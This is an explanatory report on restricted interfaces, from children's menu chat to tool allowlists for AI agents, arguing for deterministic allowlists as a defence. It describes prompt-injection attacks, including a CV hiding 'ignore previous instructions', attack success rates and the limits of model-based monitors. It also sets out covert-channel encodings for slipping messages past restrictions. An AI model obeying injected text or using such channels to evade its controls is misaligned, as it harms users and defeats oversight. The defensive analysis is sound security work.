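# Safety by restricted interfaces, from menu chat in children's games to tool lists for AI agents

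## What is a restricted interface, and what would a guarantee be?

A restricted interface allows only the messages or actions its designer chose in advance. With ordinary moderation, by contrast, people write what they like, and software or staff judge each message as it arrives.

Toontown Online, Disney's multiplayer game for children aged seven and older, had an interface of this kind called SpeedChat. To greet a stranger, a child opened a menu and clicked "Hello", because the game did not let children type to strangers. Disney's patent on the system, *Multi-user interactive communication network environment*, lists the first menu's other entries as "Goodbye", "Happy", "Sad", "Friendly", "Battle" and "Toontasks", some of which opened further menus of ready-made phrases.

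A customer-service chatbot can work in a similar way. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sketches one with three actions: fetch a link to the customer's last order, send the customer to the password settings page, or send them to the payment settings page. The customer can write anything, but the language model that reads the message can only pick from these three actions.

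Disney restricted what players could do in the game because it could not know who was at the keyboard. With a chatbot, the designer restricts the program instead, since a hostile customer might talk the model into something the designer cannot predict. Both designers limit the possible results, so less depends on judging the input correctly.

The chatbot is a simple AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions through software. Each action it requests is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values it needs, called arguments, such as the address, subject and text of an email. The game's menu and the chatbot's three actions are both allowlists ("whitelists" in older texts), which means the system permits only what is on the list, whereas with a blocklist it permits everything except what is on the list. A monitor is software outside the restricted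 party that allows or denies each message or action, for instance by checking it against one of these lists.

Unlike children's games with menu chat, AI agents read text that strangers wrote, some of which may be hostile. This text is called untrusted content. The AI company Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script that a browsing agent meets as a possible carrier of malicious instructions. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant, who has no access to the system, hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and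 the model may obey.

Whether a restriction works depends on whom it has to stop. A threat model is a statement of who the adversary is and what they can see and do. Disney's patent describes one adversary, a person who asks a child a series of questions to extract a home address, phone number or school name. For the recruiter's system, the adversary is anyone who can submit a CV.

### Four degrees of restriction

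The tightest restriction is a fixed list of whole messages or whole actions. In games this is menu chat, where users pick prewritten phrases and cannot type. The equivalent for agents is the chatbot with three actions.

A form with blanks allows somewhat more choice. The designer writes the frame, and the user or model fills each gap from a set of allowed values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a prewritten database query with placeholders that the agent completes. A structured action is one that must fit a fixed form like this, with every argument limited to a stated type or set of values.

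The next arrangement is word-list chat, in which users can type any message made up of words on an allowlist. In Toontown Rewritten, a fan-run revival of Disney's game, a player who types a word outside the list produces an animal noise instead, according to the Toontown Rewritten Wiki's *SpeedChat Plus*. The loosest arrangement is filtered free text, which allows anything the software doesn't recognise as bad.

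The number of possible messages multiplies quickly. Suppose a designer starts with 20 phrases, and a reviewer needs five seconds to read and approve each message.

| Degree of restriction | What the user can send | Possible messages | Time to read them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | One of 20 whole phrases | 20 | Under two minutes |
| Form with blanks | One of 20 phrases, each with two blanks, and 200 nouns to choose from for each blank | 800,000 | About 1,100 hours |
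| Approved words | Any five words in a row from a list of 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | About 160 million years |
| Filtered free text | Any 30 characters, using 26 letters and the space | About 9 × 10⁴², less what the filter stops | About 10³⁶ years |

The number of possible messages in the form is the number of phrases times the number of nouns raised to the power of the number of blanks, here 20 × 200². With approved words, it is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length in words. Each word added to the message multiplies the total by a thousand, so trimming the vocabulary a little doesn't make the total manageable.

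A reviewer could read the form's 20 phrases and 200 nouns separately in under twenty minutes, but this would show that the form is safe only if harmless parts could not combine into a harmful sentence. In Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat (or BlockChat™ from Disney finally arrives)* (2007), Randy Farmer, who designed early online worlds, recalls a case where they did. At a meeting with Disney in 1996, someone proposed a sentence builder with a limited vocabulary of safe words. Disney's project manager had already tried this at KA-Worlds, an online project for children in hospital. The team there had spent several weeks on drop-down menus that offered only basic grammar and nouns such as animals, cars and objects in the world. Within minutes, the first 14-year-old boy to test it made a crude innuendo about a giraffe and a bunny. The story is second-hand and was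 published eleven years after the meeting, but the number of possible combinations makes it plausible.

Sometimes checking the parts is enough. Toontown also had a name generator with several million combinations. *Building a Massively Multiplayer Game for the Million* (Mine, Shochet and Hughston, 2003) gives "Good ol' Barney Fizzlehoffer" as an example. Nobody read all the combinations, but the worst likely result was a silly name. Numbers are even easier to check. If a payment tool accepts only amounts up to $50 and only recipients on a list, a short proof covers every possible call. Fields that accept open text can't be covered this way, so the message body of a mail tool should be treated as free text even if the recipient is fixed.

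Children can get around a word list by using allowed words to stand in for other words. *Learning the "Dictionary Dance"*, by ModSquad, a company that moderates children's worlds, quotes a child who gives their age as "tent ears gold", meaning ten years old. Filters on free text instead have to recognise everything bad that anyone might invent. During Toontown's testing, Mine and colleagues found that they could not build an automatic filter that adequately stopped offensive names. Players could still type a name of their own, but a customer service representative had to accept it first.

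### Refusing by default

The preference for allowlists is older than both menu-chat games and AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for controlling access to shared computers. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is to base decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so the default is no access and the designer has to justify each exception. They credit this principle to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

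The designer of any large system will overlook something. An allowlist keeps out whatever the designer overlooked, while a blocklist lets it in. If a child wants to say that a tooth fell out and the menu has no such phrase, the child may complain, and the designer then learns of the gap. A blocklist lets a new insult through from the day someone coins it, and the hole may go unnoticed for a long time because ordinary users never try it. Similarly, if a company connects a new tool to its systems, an agent with an allowlist cannot use the tool until somebody adds it to the list, whereas an agent with a blocklist can use it at once, and so can anyone who hijacks the agent.

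The case against blocklists is particularly strong for prompt injection. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can say the same thing in infinitely many ways.

An allowlist's refusal by default confines possible errors to the items somebody chose to include, and a person can check every item on a short list. It does not protect against bad judgement about those items. If the designer lists a refund tool without noticing that it accepts any amount, the default will not block an excessive refund. It also does not prevent harm from combinations of allowed items, which may be why Toontown Rewritten has a blocklist as well as a list of approved words.

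### A guarantee and a low rate

In this report, a guarantee is a claim that a stated harm cannot happen under a stated threat model and assumptions. A low measured rate of successful attacks means only that testers tried a number of attacks and few of them worked.

Attack success rates for AI agents have become low. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8.

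Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios does not prove that attacks never succeed. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. But attackers don't choose attacks at random, since they search for one that works and then reuse it.

Attackers can succeed much more often if they keep trying. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6 percent without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 percent chance of success, the rate without safeguards would have passed 99 percent by the 24th attempt, so some of the test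 cases must have been much harder than others. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. A success rate therefore applies only to a particular model, setting, set of attacks and number of attempts.

The set of attacks used in testing is also a weak point. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that a large set of test attacks may contain the same attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Rates also need to be measured again for each new model, and they do not all improve together. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test. But in tests without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the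 models compared.

Rates are still useful. Saltzer and Schroeder accepted that a mechanism that makes accidental bypass very improbable is often essential for preventing mistakes. But attackers improve with practice, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought it ill-advised to rely on such a mechanism against a systematic attack by another user.

### What a guarantee has to state

A guarantee must first define the harm it rules out, in terms that software can check. Disney's standard, as Farmer remembers it, was that no child would suffer harassment, even harassment the child did not notice. No monitor can enforce that standard, because whether a message is harassment can depend on how it is used. "Missed me", a phrase in the patent's battle menu, is playful when said once but becomes a taunt when repeated many times. A monitor can check that a message is on the list, but the claim that the list prevents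 harassment needs a separate argument.

Mine and colleagues made a narrower claim for SpeedChat, that players could not use it to divulge personal information. Even this claim assumes that nobody can alter the phrases in transit, which is why Disney encrypted them. It also assumes that the players have not agreed on a code. Eight clicks on a menu of 20 phrases give about 26 billion combinations (20⁸), more than enough to represent any ten-digit phone number. Two strangers who could talk only through the menu would find such a code hard to set up, but the guarantee depends on that difficulty and should include it as an assumption.

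A complete guarantee for the customer-service chatbot might specify a harm, an adversary and a set of assumptions. The harm is that the chatbot changes a customer's payment details. The adversary is anyone who can put text in front of the model, including the customer, with as many attempts as they like. The assumptions are that the monitor runs only the three listed actions, that none of them changes any data, and that "last order" always refers to the logged-in account, never to an account number supplied by the model. If these assumptions hold, no text the attacker writes can make the chatbot change payment details. The attacker may still get the chatbot to open the wrong settings page, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Formal security definitions express the same elements mathematically.

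A guarantee also assumes that the restricted party cannot change the restriction. Players can tamper with the copy of the game on their own computers, so an on-screen menu guarantees little unless the server also checks the messages it receives. Saltzer and Schroeder required such a check for every access to every object. Disney's patent gives each phrase an identifier, for the stated purpose of letting players with menus in different languages understand each other. The identifiers would also make the server's check simple, because if messages carry only identifiers, they have no place for an unlisted word.

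With an agent, the corresponding mistake is to write the restriction into the prompt. A model told to use only three tools can still use all thirty if the interface lets it call them. David C explains that a language model predicts the next fragment of text from everything so far and enforces no boundary between its instructions and the other text it reads. The post therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker can make the agent use any tool it has, and to constrain its actions with deterministic safeguards that are not themselves language models.

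A second language model set to watch the first does not meet that requirement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues grant that such detectors make attacks harder, since an attack now has to work on both models, but the defence remains heuristic and cannot rule out every attack. An attacker's arguments cannot change the result of code that compares the name of a tool with a list of three. Such code is also short, which Saltzer and Schroeder considered essential in a protection mechanism because ordinary use does not reveal the flaws, so somebody has to be able to find them by reading the code line by line.

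## How did children's games restrict chat, and what did they promise?

Menu chat grew out of a plan to have no chat. In 1996 Disney was considering HercWorld, an online world based on its forthcoming film *Hercules*. It consulted Electric Communities, which Randy Farmer had founded with Chip Morningstar and Douglas Crockford. Farmer recalls in Habitat Chronicles that Disney wanted no swearing, sex or innuendo, and nothing that would let a child, or an adult posing as one, upset another child. Disney also wanted to rule out harassment that the child did not notice.

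Moderators usually rely partly on complaints, but a child who hasn't noticed the harassment won't complain, so staff would have had to read every message to meet the standard. Farmer's company told Disney that HercWorld could not have chat because moderating it would be exorbitantly expensive. Someone at Disney suggested letting players build sentences from safe words, but that had already failed at KA-Worlds.

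Dropping chat was not enough either. In HercWorld, which never opened, the designers wanted children to push Roman columns and blocks around to solve puzzles and make buildings. Farmer pointed out that children could then arrange the blocks to spell a swear word or a phone number. He had seen players of his earlier online worlds use objects in ways nobody had planned. In a shared world, players can send messages with anything that one player can move and another can see, so removing the chat box removes only the most convenient way to send them.

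The first menu came a few years later. Brian Bowman had worked with Farmer's company on a children's world for Cartoon Network that proved too ambitious to fund. He had since moved to Disney to run the online side of Zoog Disney, a block of television programmes for pre-teens, and wanted a simple two-dimensional chat world. Disney still insisted on its standard and did not want to pay for heavy moderation, so Bowman offered users only complete sentences, dozens of them, suited to the activities in the world. Vaz Douglas, the project manager, liked to call this "Chatless Chat". Disney ran it for about six months, and Farmer doubts that it was ever very popular.

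The menu let Disney judge messages before launch instead of during play. Someone could read the few dozen sentences on it beforehand, so every message that children sent would already have been reviewed.

### SpeedChat

Toontown Online, which opened in June 2003, used the same idea on a larger scale. Shochet, Ranalli and Schell (2017), in *A Multi-User Interactive Communication Network Environment*, the European version of Disney's patent, describe how players send messages. In the first menu, an arrow marks the categories that lead to further phrases. "Battle", for example, opens a second menu with "Nice shot", "Run", "We are in trouble" and "Hurry up". Picking "Hurry up" produces the message "Let's hurry up the battle", because a category's title can become part of the phrase. The message appears in a bubble above the player's character. Everyone nearby can read it, unless the player chooses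 to "whisper" it to one friend.

Some of the phrases depend on what the player is doing. Under "Toontasks" and then "My tasks", a player might find "I need to recover a blackboard from the Cogs in Toontown Central", the Cogs being the game's robot villains. *Have a look at this*, a post by Maleficent2 on a Disney fan forum, reproduces a promotional email from Disney with another example, "I need to defeat 10 Legal Eagles". The game fills in the details of these sentences from its own record of the player's tasks. A Toontown player can choose only whether to send the finished sentence, whereas the child at KA-Worlds chose the nouns.

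The server passes on only the phrase's identifier, and each recipient's computer looks up the words in its own stored library. Shochet and colleagues point out that this protects the recipient, who can see only phrases from that library. If a player alters their copy of the game to send "Where do you live?", an unaltered copy at the other end has nothing to display, because the sentence has no identifier. Encryption is less help against this player, whose copy of the game includes whatever it uses to encrypt messages. Two players could still alter both their libraries to show each other anything, but they would first have to arrange this outside the game.

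Mine and colleagues claim that players cannot divulge personal information through SpeedChat. This claim depends on what the sentences contain. None of them includes a child's name, address or phone number, and two strangers have no agreed code that would give the harmless sentences other meanings. In *Postmortem*, Goslin (2004), whose team built the game, gives a different reason, which is that the set of possible sentences is finite. That does not establish the claim, because word-list chat and even ordinary typing are also finite if messages have a maximum length.

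The menu also stops strangers from asking for the information, which matters as much as stopping children from giving it. A child limited to "Yes" and "No" can still reveal a lot to someone who can ask anything, because twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among about a million (2²⁰). In SpeedChat both people had to use the menu, so a stranger could not ask "Is your school in Ohio?"

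Disney's developers promised less about harassment. The menu limited how nasty a single message could be. According to Goslin, the worst thing one player could say to another was "You stink!", and anyone who had heard it too often could teleport to another copy of the world. Mine and colleagues also tried to minimise what players call griefing, which is repeatedly harassing others to spoil their game. For instance, they left out fights between players and gave characters no way to steal. Minimising harassment falls well short of the standard for HercWorld, which was that no child should suffer any.

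Mine and colleagues had feared that a menu would be too restrictive for a large multiplayer game, but they report that most users were quite positive about it. The phrases always suited the game, newcomers did not have to learn the jargon that experienced players use elsewhere, and poor typists did not have to worry about spelling. Most of the phrases were friendly and encouraged players to cooperate. In focus tests, all this helped shy players overcome their inhibitions. The evidence is thin because it comes from the product's own makers, who give no figures. Players who found the menu unbearable may also have left without saying why.

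Still, the explanation is plausible, partly because Toontown did not require much talking. Players joined a battle by walking up to it and a mini-game by hopping on the same trolley as the other players. During a battle, everyone could see which moves the others had chosen. Players could not trade with each other, so they had no need to haggle. Goslin writes that SpeedChat let players say everything they needed to say to play. This was easier to achieve because the designers had also reduced what players needed to say. A menu would probably have worked less well in a game built around negotiation.

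### Secret Friends

Children who already knew each other could get permission to type. One child got a randomly generated password from the game and gave it to the other outside the game. When the second child entered the password, the server marked the two as "Secret Friends" and let them type freely to each other. Other players nearby could not read their messages. Shochet and colleagues suggest showing those players a generic noise instead, such as "meow, meow" or "bark, bark".

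According to Mine and colleagues, each password worked only once and expired after 48 hours if unused, and each player could have only a limited number of secret friends. These rules limit the damage from a leaked password. If a child posts one on a public message board, only the first stranger to enter it gains access, and only within two days. Disney's servers also filtered everything that secret friends typed and kept a log that staff could check if a customer complained. The first claim of Disney's US patent covers the combination of the two systems, in which users have only the menu until they establish an authenticated relationship.

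Mine and colleagues write that players could not exchange the passwords in the game, and that this ensured players could chat freely only with people they already communicated with elsewhere.

The first claim covers the whole game, but the menu could only keep passwords out of chat. It didn't limit what players did with objects. Farmer's remark about the Roman blocks applied here too, and players later passed passwords to each other by arranging furniture.

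The second claim is narrower than it may sound to a parent. Mine and colleagues describe the recipient as a "real-world acquaintance", but a password shows only that two people had some contact outside Toontown. Shochet and colleagues list handwritten notes, telephone calls, email and chat-room programs as ways to pass it on, so an adult who had met a child in an unrestricted chat room could have obtained the password there. Farmer says the idea was for children to print out their codes and hand them over in the playground, and calls it an "end-run" around Disney's standard.

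Once two players could type to each other, the menu no longer protected them. They depended on a filter, which could miss things, and on staff who looked at the log after a complaint. According to the email that Maleficent2 copied out, accounts for players under 13 also had to have a separate parent password, which controlled the chat settings.

### What the privacy law required

Toontown's developers also had to consider the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), a US law that covers children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out the details in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (1999), which took effect in April 2000. The rule requires operators of children's websites to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child, with a few exceptions.

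Chat falls under the rule even if the operator never asks the child for information, because a child may type a name or address where other people can read it. The FTC considered chat rooms and bulletin boards that were open to everyone the most serious safety risk, since they let children communicate freely with strangers. However, operators could avoid the consent requirement if they removed all identifying information from a message before it became public and also deleted it from their own records, because the FTC did not then count the information as "collected". A site that let children type would need a filter or a person to find every such detail in time, but a site with menu chat would not need this check because children could only choose prewritten messages.

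Shochet and colleagues state that the menu complies with COPPA because it limits players to predetermined words and phrases. This is Disney's own claim in a patent, not an FTC ruling. It seems sound for chat between players, but it cannot cover the whole game. A company still has to follow COPPA if it asks children for an email address at registration or lets them type. COPPA also does not address harassment, so a menu that complies with it could still contain insults.

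Under the present rule, an operator must take "reasonable measures" to delete "all or virtually all" personal information from a child's posts before they become public (FPF 2025, a marked-up copy of the rule by the Future of Privacy Forum). A good filter can meet that requirement even if it occasionally misses something, so operators now have less legal reason to prefer a menu.

### Club Penguin's filters and moderators

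Goslin lists low running costs among Toontown's successes. Costs were low partly because the game needed no support staff inside the world. People did have to approve the names that players typed for their characters, but nobody had to watch SpeedChat. Club Penguin, a children's world that opened in 2005 and that Disney later bought, relied much more on staff. It became far larger than Zoog Disney's experiment. Redfern, Williams and Horgan (2026) report in *Club Penguin* that the game had 200 million registered avatars at its peak.

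The Spokesman-Review's *Safe surfing* describes two kinds of chat that parents could choose between. In Ultimate Safe Chat, a child picked greetings, questions and statements from a menu. In Standard Safe Chat, the child typed, and a filter blocked anything it recognised as offensive or insulting. GameYum, citing Club Penguin's site, adds that children in the Ultimate mode saw only messages from others in that mode. If this is right, a stranger using Standard Safe Chat could not question a child in the Ultimate mode.

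Standard Safe Chat's filter blocked messages without notifying the sender. If a child typed "Scram you jerk", the words appeared on the child's own screen, but other players did not see them. Chris Heatherly, who ran Club Penguin for Disney, called this technique "fake send" when he spoke to Redfern, Williams and Horgan in *Kids Online Safety, Club Penguin's Moderation Playbook* (2026). He said Club Penguin used it for doubtful messages, while a curse word or a known racist term led to a ban. He found that bullies mostly stopped when they got no reaction.

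Fake send probably also made the filter harder to probe, since a blocked message looked just like one that nobody had answered. But a child whose harmless message was blocked by mistake would not know it, and might think the other players were being unfriendly.

Unlike a menu, the filter needed constant updating. Lane Merrifield, one of Club Penguin's founders, told GamesIndustry.biz's *MMO Week* that two-thirds of the company's staff worked in areas such as moderation and customer service. He said they were adding 500 to 1,000 words to the filters every day because of new slang and pop songs that gave innocent words a second meaning. Koster (2008), in *AGDC08*, quoted these figures in May 2008. At that pace, the filters would have grown by 180,000 to 365,000 words a year.

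Five years later, the company had more than 200 moderators in four locations, according to *How Club Penguin Teaches Kids About Safe Social Networking* (Leticia, 2013). Disney had paid for Leticia, a blogger, to visit the headquarters. A moderator checked every penguin's name for personal details before the child could enter. Other staff scanned conversations in five languages and looked for players who asked others for their address. A first offence brought a warning, and further offences brought a 24-hour ban, then a 72-hour ban, then a permanent one.

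Human moderators could deal with behaviour that no word list would catch. Heatherly describes players who turned their penguins red and told penguins of other colours to change or leave the room. Every word they used could be on an allowlist, yet the behaviour was still a rehearsal of racism. But he also says that moderators could only respond to what had already happened, and that there were too many igloos, the players' homes, for staff to watch.

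Club Penguin's representatives made different promises at different times. Karen Mason, the communications director, told The Spokesman-Review that the whole goal was to stop members from revealing personal information. Merrifield went further, saying that the company had not had a single reportable incident, but he did not explain what counted as reportable. Heatherly, who no longer works for Disney and has less reason to promote the game, recalls that predators were constantly trying to reach children there. He thinks Club Penguin was never completely safe, but that a determined effort could keep such a place "mostly safe".

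In Ultimate Safe Chat, the promise about personal information depended on the menu, as it did in SpeedChat, and would have held without any moderators. In Standard Safe Chat, it depended on the filter and on the people who updated it and watched the conversations. When a fan-run copy of the game, Club Penguin Online, operated without those filters and moderators, a BBC investigation found it full of racist and sexual messages, as Kotaku reported.

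### Word lists and chat levels

Later systems gave players more freedom than a menu but still limited what they could type. Disney added SpeedChat Plus, a form of word-list chat, alongside the older menu. In Pixie Hollow, a Disney game about fairies, other players saw only words in the game's dictionary, and parents could turn the feature off, according to a fan wiki's copy of the policy, Disney's Online Worlds' *Learn All About Pixie Hollow's Game and Chat Policies*. Unlike Secret Friends, SpeedChat Plus worked between strangers. Its dictionary in Toontown Online contained no digits or number words, according to the Toontown Rewritten Wiki, so a player could not simply type out a phone number or an age.

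Disney's Pixie Hollow policy describes the chat as filtered and moderated, and it tells players never to give anyone their real name, phone number or home address. Players who had only SpeedChat would hardly have needed that instruction, since their menu gave them no way to break it. Disney did not claim that the SpeedChat Plus dictionary made it impossible to share personal information, and its promise there depended partly on children behaving well and on staff dealing with those who didn't.

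Wizard101, which KingsIsle Entertainment released in 2008, offers several levels of chat in the same world. Some players can only choose from a menu, while others can type words from a dictionary, as Wizard101's guide explains. Adults can apply for a more open channel, which is off by default, but they must be paying members and prove their age with a credit card, according to Wizard101's *Chat, Friends & Groups*. Players of any age can also exchange codes with friends they know outside the game, much as in Toontown, though players under 13 need a parent's permission first.

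The game filters each message separately for every reader. Smith, a patent agent who has played the game for more than 15 years, explains in *The Magic of Patents* that an adult's message may appear in full to other adults while a younger player sees dots in place of some words. As the adult types, words visible to players aged 13 and over appear in white, words visible only to adults in yellow, and words visible to nobody in red. Adults can therefore share a world with children without accepting the children's limits. However, a child's safety depends on whether the company has assigned each word to the right age level.

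Roblox once had a phrase menu called SafeChat. Filtered typing is now the default, according to Roblox's help pages, but the company's *An Update on Our Age Check to Chat Fast-Follow Roadmap* (2026) includes plans for a new service with preset phrases. The makers of Wizard101 let parents choose the type of chat. Their *Online Safety* page for Pirate101, a sister game, labels text chat "safe" and menu chat "safer".

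## How did players get round chat menus and word lists?

According to Habitat Chronicles, a 14-year-old ended the experiment at KA-Worlds with the sentence "I want to stick my long-necked Giraffe up your fluffy white bunny". The innuendo comes from "stick" and "up your" rather than from the nouns, and a sentence builder can hardly do without verbs and prepositions. If the team had removed "stick", another player would probably have tried "put".

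Players did not have to agree on the joke's meaning beforehand. Another teenager would get it at once, while a seven-year-old might see only a strange remark about animals. Disney's standard covered harassment that the child did not notice, so it made no difference whether the seven-year-old understood the joke.

### Substitutes for forbidden words

Children who could type easily replaced a missing word with a permitted one. Sharon Duke Estroff, a parenting columnist, explored BarbieGirls.com, where a filter turned every number into symbols, whether a child typed "7" or "seven". At a party in the game, one player wrote "Won and Too" to mean 12, then described herself as "the number before". Another said she was "mine", meaning nine. In another virtual world, Estroff saw children ask "How many dots are you?" and answer with a row of full stops.

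Children in word-list games have also given their age by typing the letter "i" once for each year, or shared a name by telling others to read only the first letters of a harmless sentence. In Petpet Park, a children's game whose word list left out numbers and place names, one player wrote "train i dad" for Trinidad. A live moderator removed the player almost immediately, but anyone nearby could already have read the message.

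These tricks use knowledge that any two speakers of a language share. A designer can delete the word "nine", but children can still count, and they still know which words rhyme with "nine". SpeedChat Plus, Toontown's word-list chat, was open to the same substitutions. To prevent them, Disney would have had to remove every word on the list, because a child can repeat any word as a tally, even one that sounds nothing like a number.

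Filters that look for bad text can also miss a sentence split across several messages if they judge each message separately. *Top 8 workarounds of kid virtual-world users* (Collier, 2008) lists what Estroff saw during a couple of weeks in Club Penguin. Children spread a sentence over several speech bubbles, put spaces between letters, or played with capitals and punctuation. They used these methods for insults and for invitations to "visit me alone in my igloo".

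These workarounds can work between strangers because the reader can guess the meaning without prior agreement. An adult could ask "How many dots are you?" and a child would soon understand the question. Players can't compose such a question from a menu of whole phrases, so those who want to pass information usually need a code.

### Passing a password in Toontown

Two Toontown players could type freely to each other if one got a six-character "Secret Friends" password to the other, so players had a good reason to invent a way to pass it inside the game. Techdirt's *Creating Family Friendly Chat More Difficult Than Imagined (1996)* reproduces a wiki page's instructions for doing this. In the page's example, the reader wants to give the password "1hh 5rj" to a player called Bob.

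The sender starts by clicking "Please be my friend!", then "I can't understand you" and "Let's work on that". If Bob clicks "Yes", the sender can begin sending the password. Its first character is 1, so the sender jumps once and clicks "OK". Bob writes down the 1 and also clicks "OK". For the h, the sender clicks "Hello!", which begins with that letter, then clicks "OK" and waits for Bob again. The second h works the same way. Five jumps give the 5, "Run!" gives the r, and "Jump!" gives the j. Bob then enters the password.

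The sender's "OK" marks the end of a character, so that a 1 followed by a 5 doesn't look like a 6. Bob's "OK" confirms that he has written the character down, so the sender never gets ahead of him. The protocols that carry data between computers have the same two features. The transfer takes 16 clicks and jumps from the sender and six clicks from Bob.

Players could also use furniture to send messages one character at a time. Disney gave them houses soon after the game opened, and later let them buy more furniture and invite visitors. Schneier on Security's *Ubiquity of Communication* (2007) quotes a fan page that explains how to arrange the picture frames in a house into the shape of a 4, click "Okay", wait for the visitor's "Okay", and then rearrange the frames into the next character. To send a space, the player clicked "Okay" without moving the frames. According to the fan page, players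 with a lot of picture frames were usually looking for secret friends, so strangers could also tell from the frames which houses to visit.

Farmer jokingly called messages spelled out in Roman blocks "Block-Chat". He drew a rule from the furniture example, which he calls the SpeedChat Corollary: "customers will always find a way to connect with each other." He heard about the furniture from someone else, but the fan pages are better evidence because players wrote them to teach other players.

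In 2003 Mine and colleagues wrote that there was "no way to swap passwords in game". They might be excused for missing the furniture method, since the houses came later, but a player could use the first-letter method to spell out a password of letters using only the menu Disney had already built. SpeedChat therefore did not keep passwords out of chat. The 48-hour limit left plenty of time for 22 clicks and jumps, and a pair of players needed the password only once. The cap on secret friends still restricted how many strangers one player could reach.

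Some players did not use codes. In a post on the Straight Dope message board, *Toontown players, have I got a secret for you!*, someone published three passwords so that players could "chat like normal people".

### Why a menu can carry any message

The players did not need Disney to make a mistake in choosing its phrases. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication in 1948, described the basic problem of communication as reproducing at one point a message selected at another, regardless of what the message means. A Techdirt commenter who quoted Shannon applied this to children's chat, concluding that people who can send any signals at all can give those signals other meanings.

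Two players can spell out any sentence with only two signals, such as "Yes" and "No", if they agree beforehand which sequence of clicks stands for each letter. Five clicks give 32 different sequences (2⁵), enough for the 26 letters of the alphabet. A reviewer who checks the menu will find nothing wrong with "Yes" or "No". Even a single signal is enough if players can choose how often to repeat it, as they did with the jumps.

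Shannon's theory also gives the speed of such a code. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A six-character password made from 26 letters and ten digits has 36⁶ possibilities, or about 2.2 billion, so specifying one takes about 31 bits. Each choice from a menu of 200 phrases carries up to 7.6 bits, so five choices are enough to send the password.

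| What the sender chooses from | Bits per choice | Choices needed to send one password |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "No" | 1 | 32 |
| Menu of 20 phrases | 4.3 | 8 |
| Menu of 200 phrases | 7.6 | 5 |
| List of 1,000 words | 10.0 | 4 |

The partners need a shared codebook to reach these speeds. They could number the 200 phrases from 0 to 199, read the password as a number in base 36, and rewrite it in base 200. The wiki's "1hh 5rj" is then 89,820,271, and the sender clicks phrases 0, 11, 45, 101 and 71. Few children would do this conversion, but a short program could. The wiki's method takes about three times as long, but anyone who can spell and count can learn it from one web page.

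Shrinking the menu does little to stop players who share a codebook. If Disney had cut a menu of 200 phrases to 20, two such players would have needed only three more clicks to send the same message, but honest players would have lost nine-tenths of their phrases.

Computer scientists call this kind of path a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973, in a paper on how to stop a program that works on private data from leaking it to the program's owner. He pointed out that a program not allowed to send messages could still vary how heavily it used the computer, and that another program could read the pattern from the changes in speed. Toontown's picture frames were a covert channel, and so were the first letters of its phrases, since players could use "Hello!" to stand for the letter h when Disney meant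 it only as a greeting.

Disney could have made the channel less useful by making the password longer. A password of 100 random characters would need 100 rounds of the wiki's procedure, which would put off most players, but a child who got it from a friend on paper would also have to type all 100 without a mistake. Mattel found a neater solution for its Barbie world, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security. To become "best friends" there, a child had to plug the friend's Barbie music player into their own computer. Players couldn't pass on the toy through jumps and picture frames, as they could a password. The commenter still expected someone to find a way round it, and copying the data that identified the toy would have been one.

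### Friendly phrases as insults

A hostile player can get round a chat menu without a partner or a code. In Hearthstone, Blizzard's two-player card game, opponents who had not added each other as friends could communicate only through six fixed expressions, called emotes. At launch these were "Thanks", "Well Played", "Greetings", "Sorry", "Oops" and "Threaten". Blizzard's designers wanted to spare players unpleasant encounters, but players soon complained of "BM", short for "bad manners".

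In *Why Do Players Misuse Emotes in Hearthstone?*, Arjoranta and Siitonen analysed 76 fan-forum discussions of emote misuse, about 332,000 words, from October 2013 to June 2015. They found that an emote's meaning depended heavily on when a player used it. "Thanks" is polite at the end of a good match but mocking just after the opponent has made a mistake. A greeting repeated during the opponent's turn means "hurry up". Many players took "Well Played" as an insult if it came from someone who was about to win, while others said they always used it sincerely and thought the complainers were too sensitive.

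Blizzard tried changing the list. During early testing it dropped an emote called "Lucky" because, in a developer's words, "it was used for evil more than good". In April 2016 it replaced "Sorry" with "Wow". Some players then called "Wow" the best emote yet for bad manners, and players who had used "Sorry" to apologise for a delay no longer had a good way to do so. Players could also annoy each other without emotes, such as by using all their time on every turn or playing unnecessary cards when they had already won. Some forum members thought the lack of chat encouraged rudeness, because nobody could confront the offender.

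Arjoranta and Siitonen make no claim about how common this was. People who post in a thread about bad manners are not typical players, and some in the study said they met insults in every match while others said they almost never did. In *Rise of Shadows Q&A* (2019), a Hearthstone developer called emotes "among the least harmful" of toxic behaviours. That seems fair if the alternative is open chat with a stranger who has just lost.

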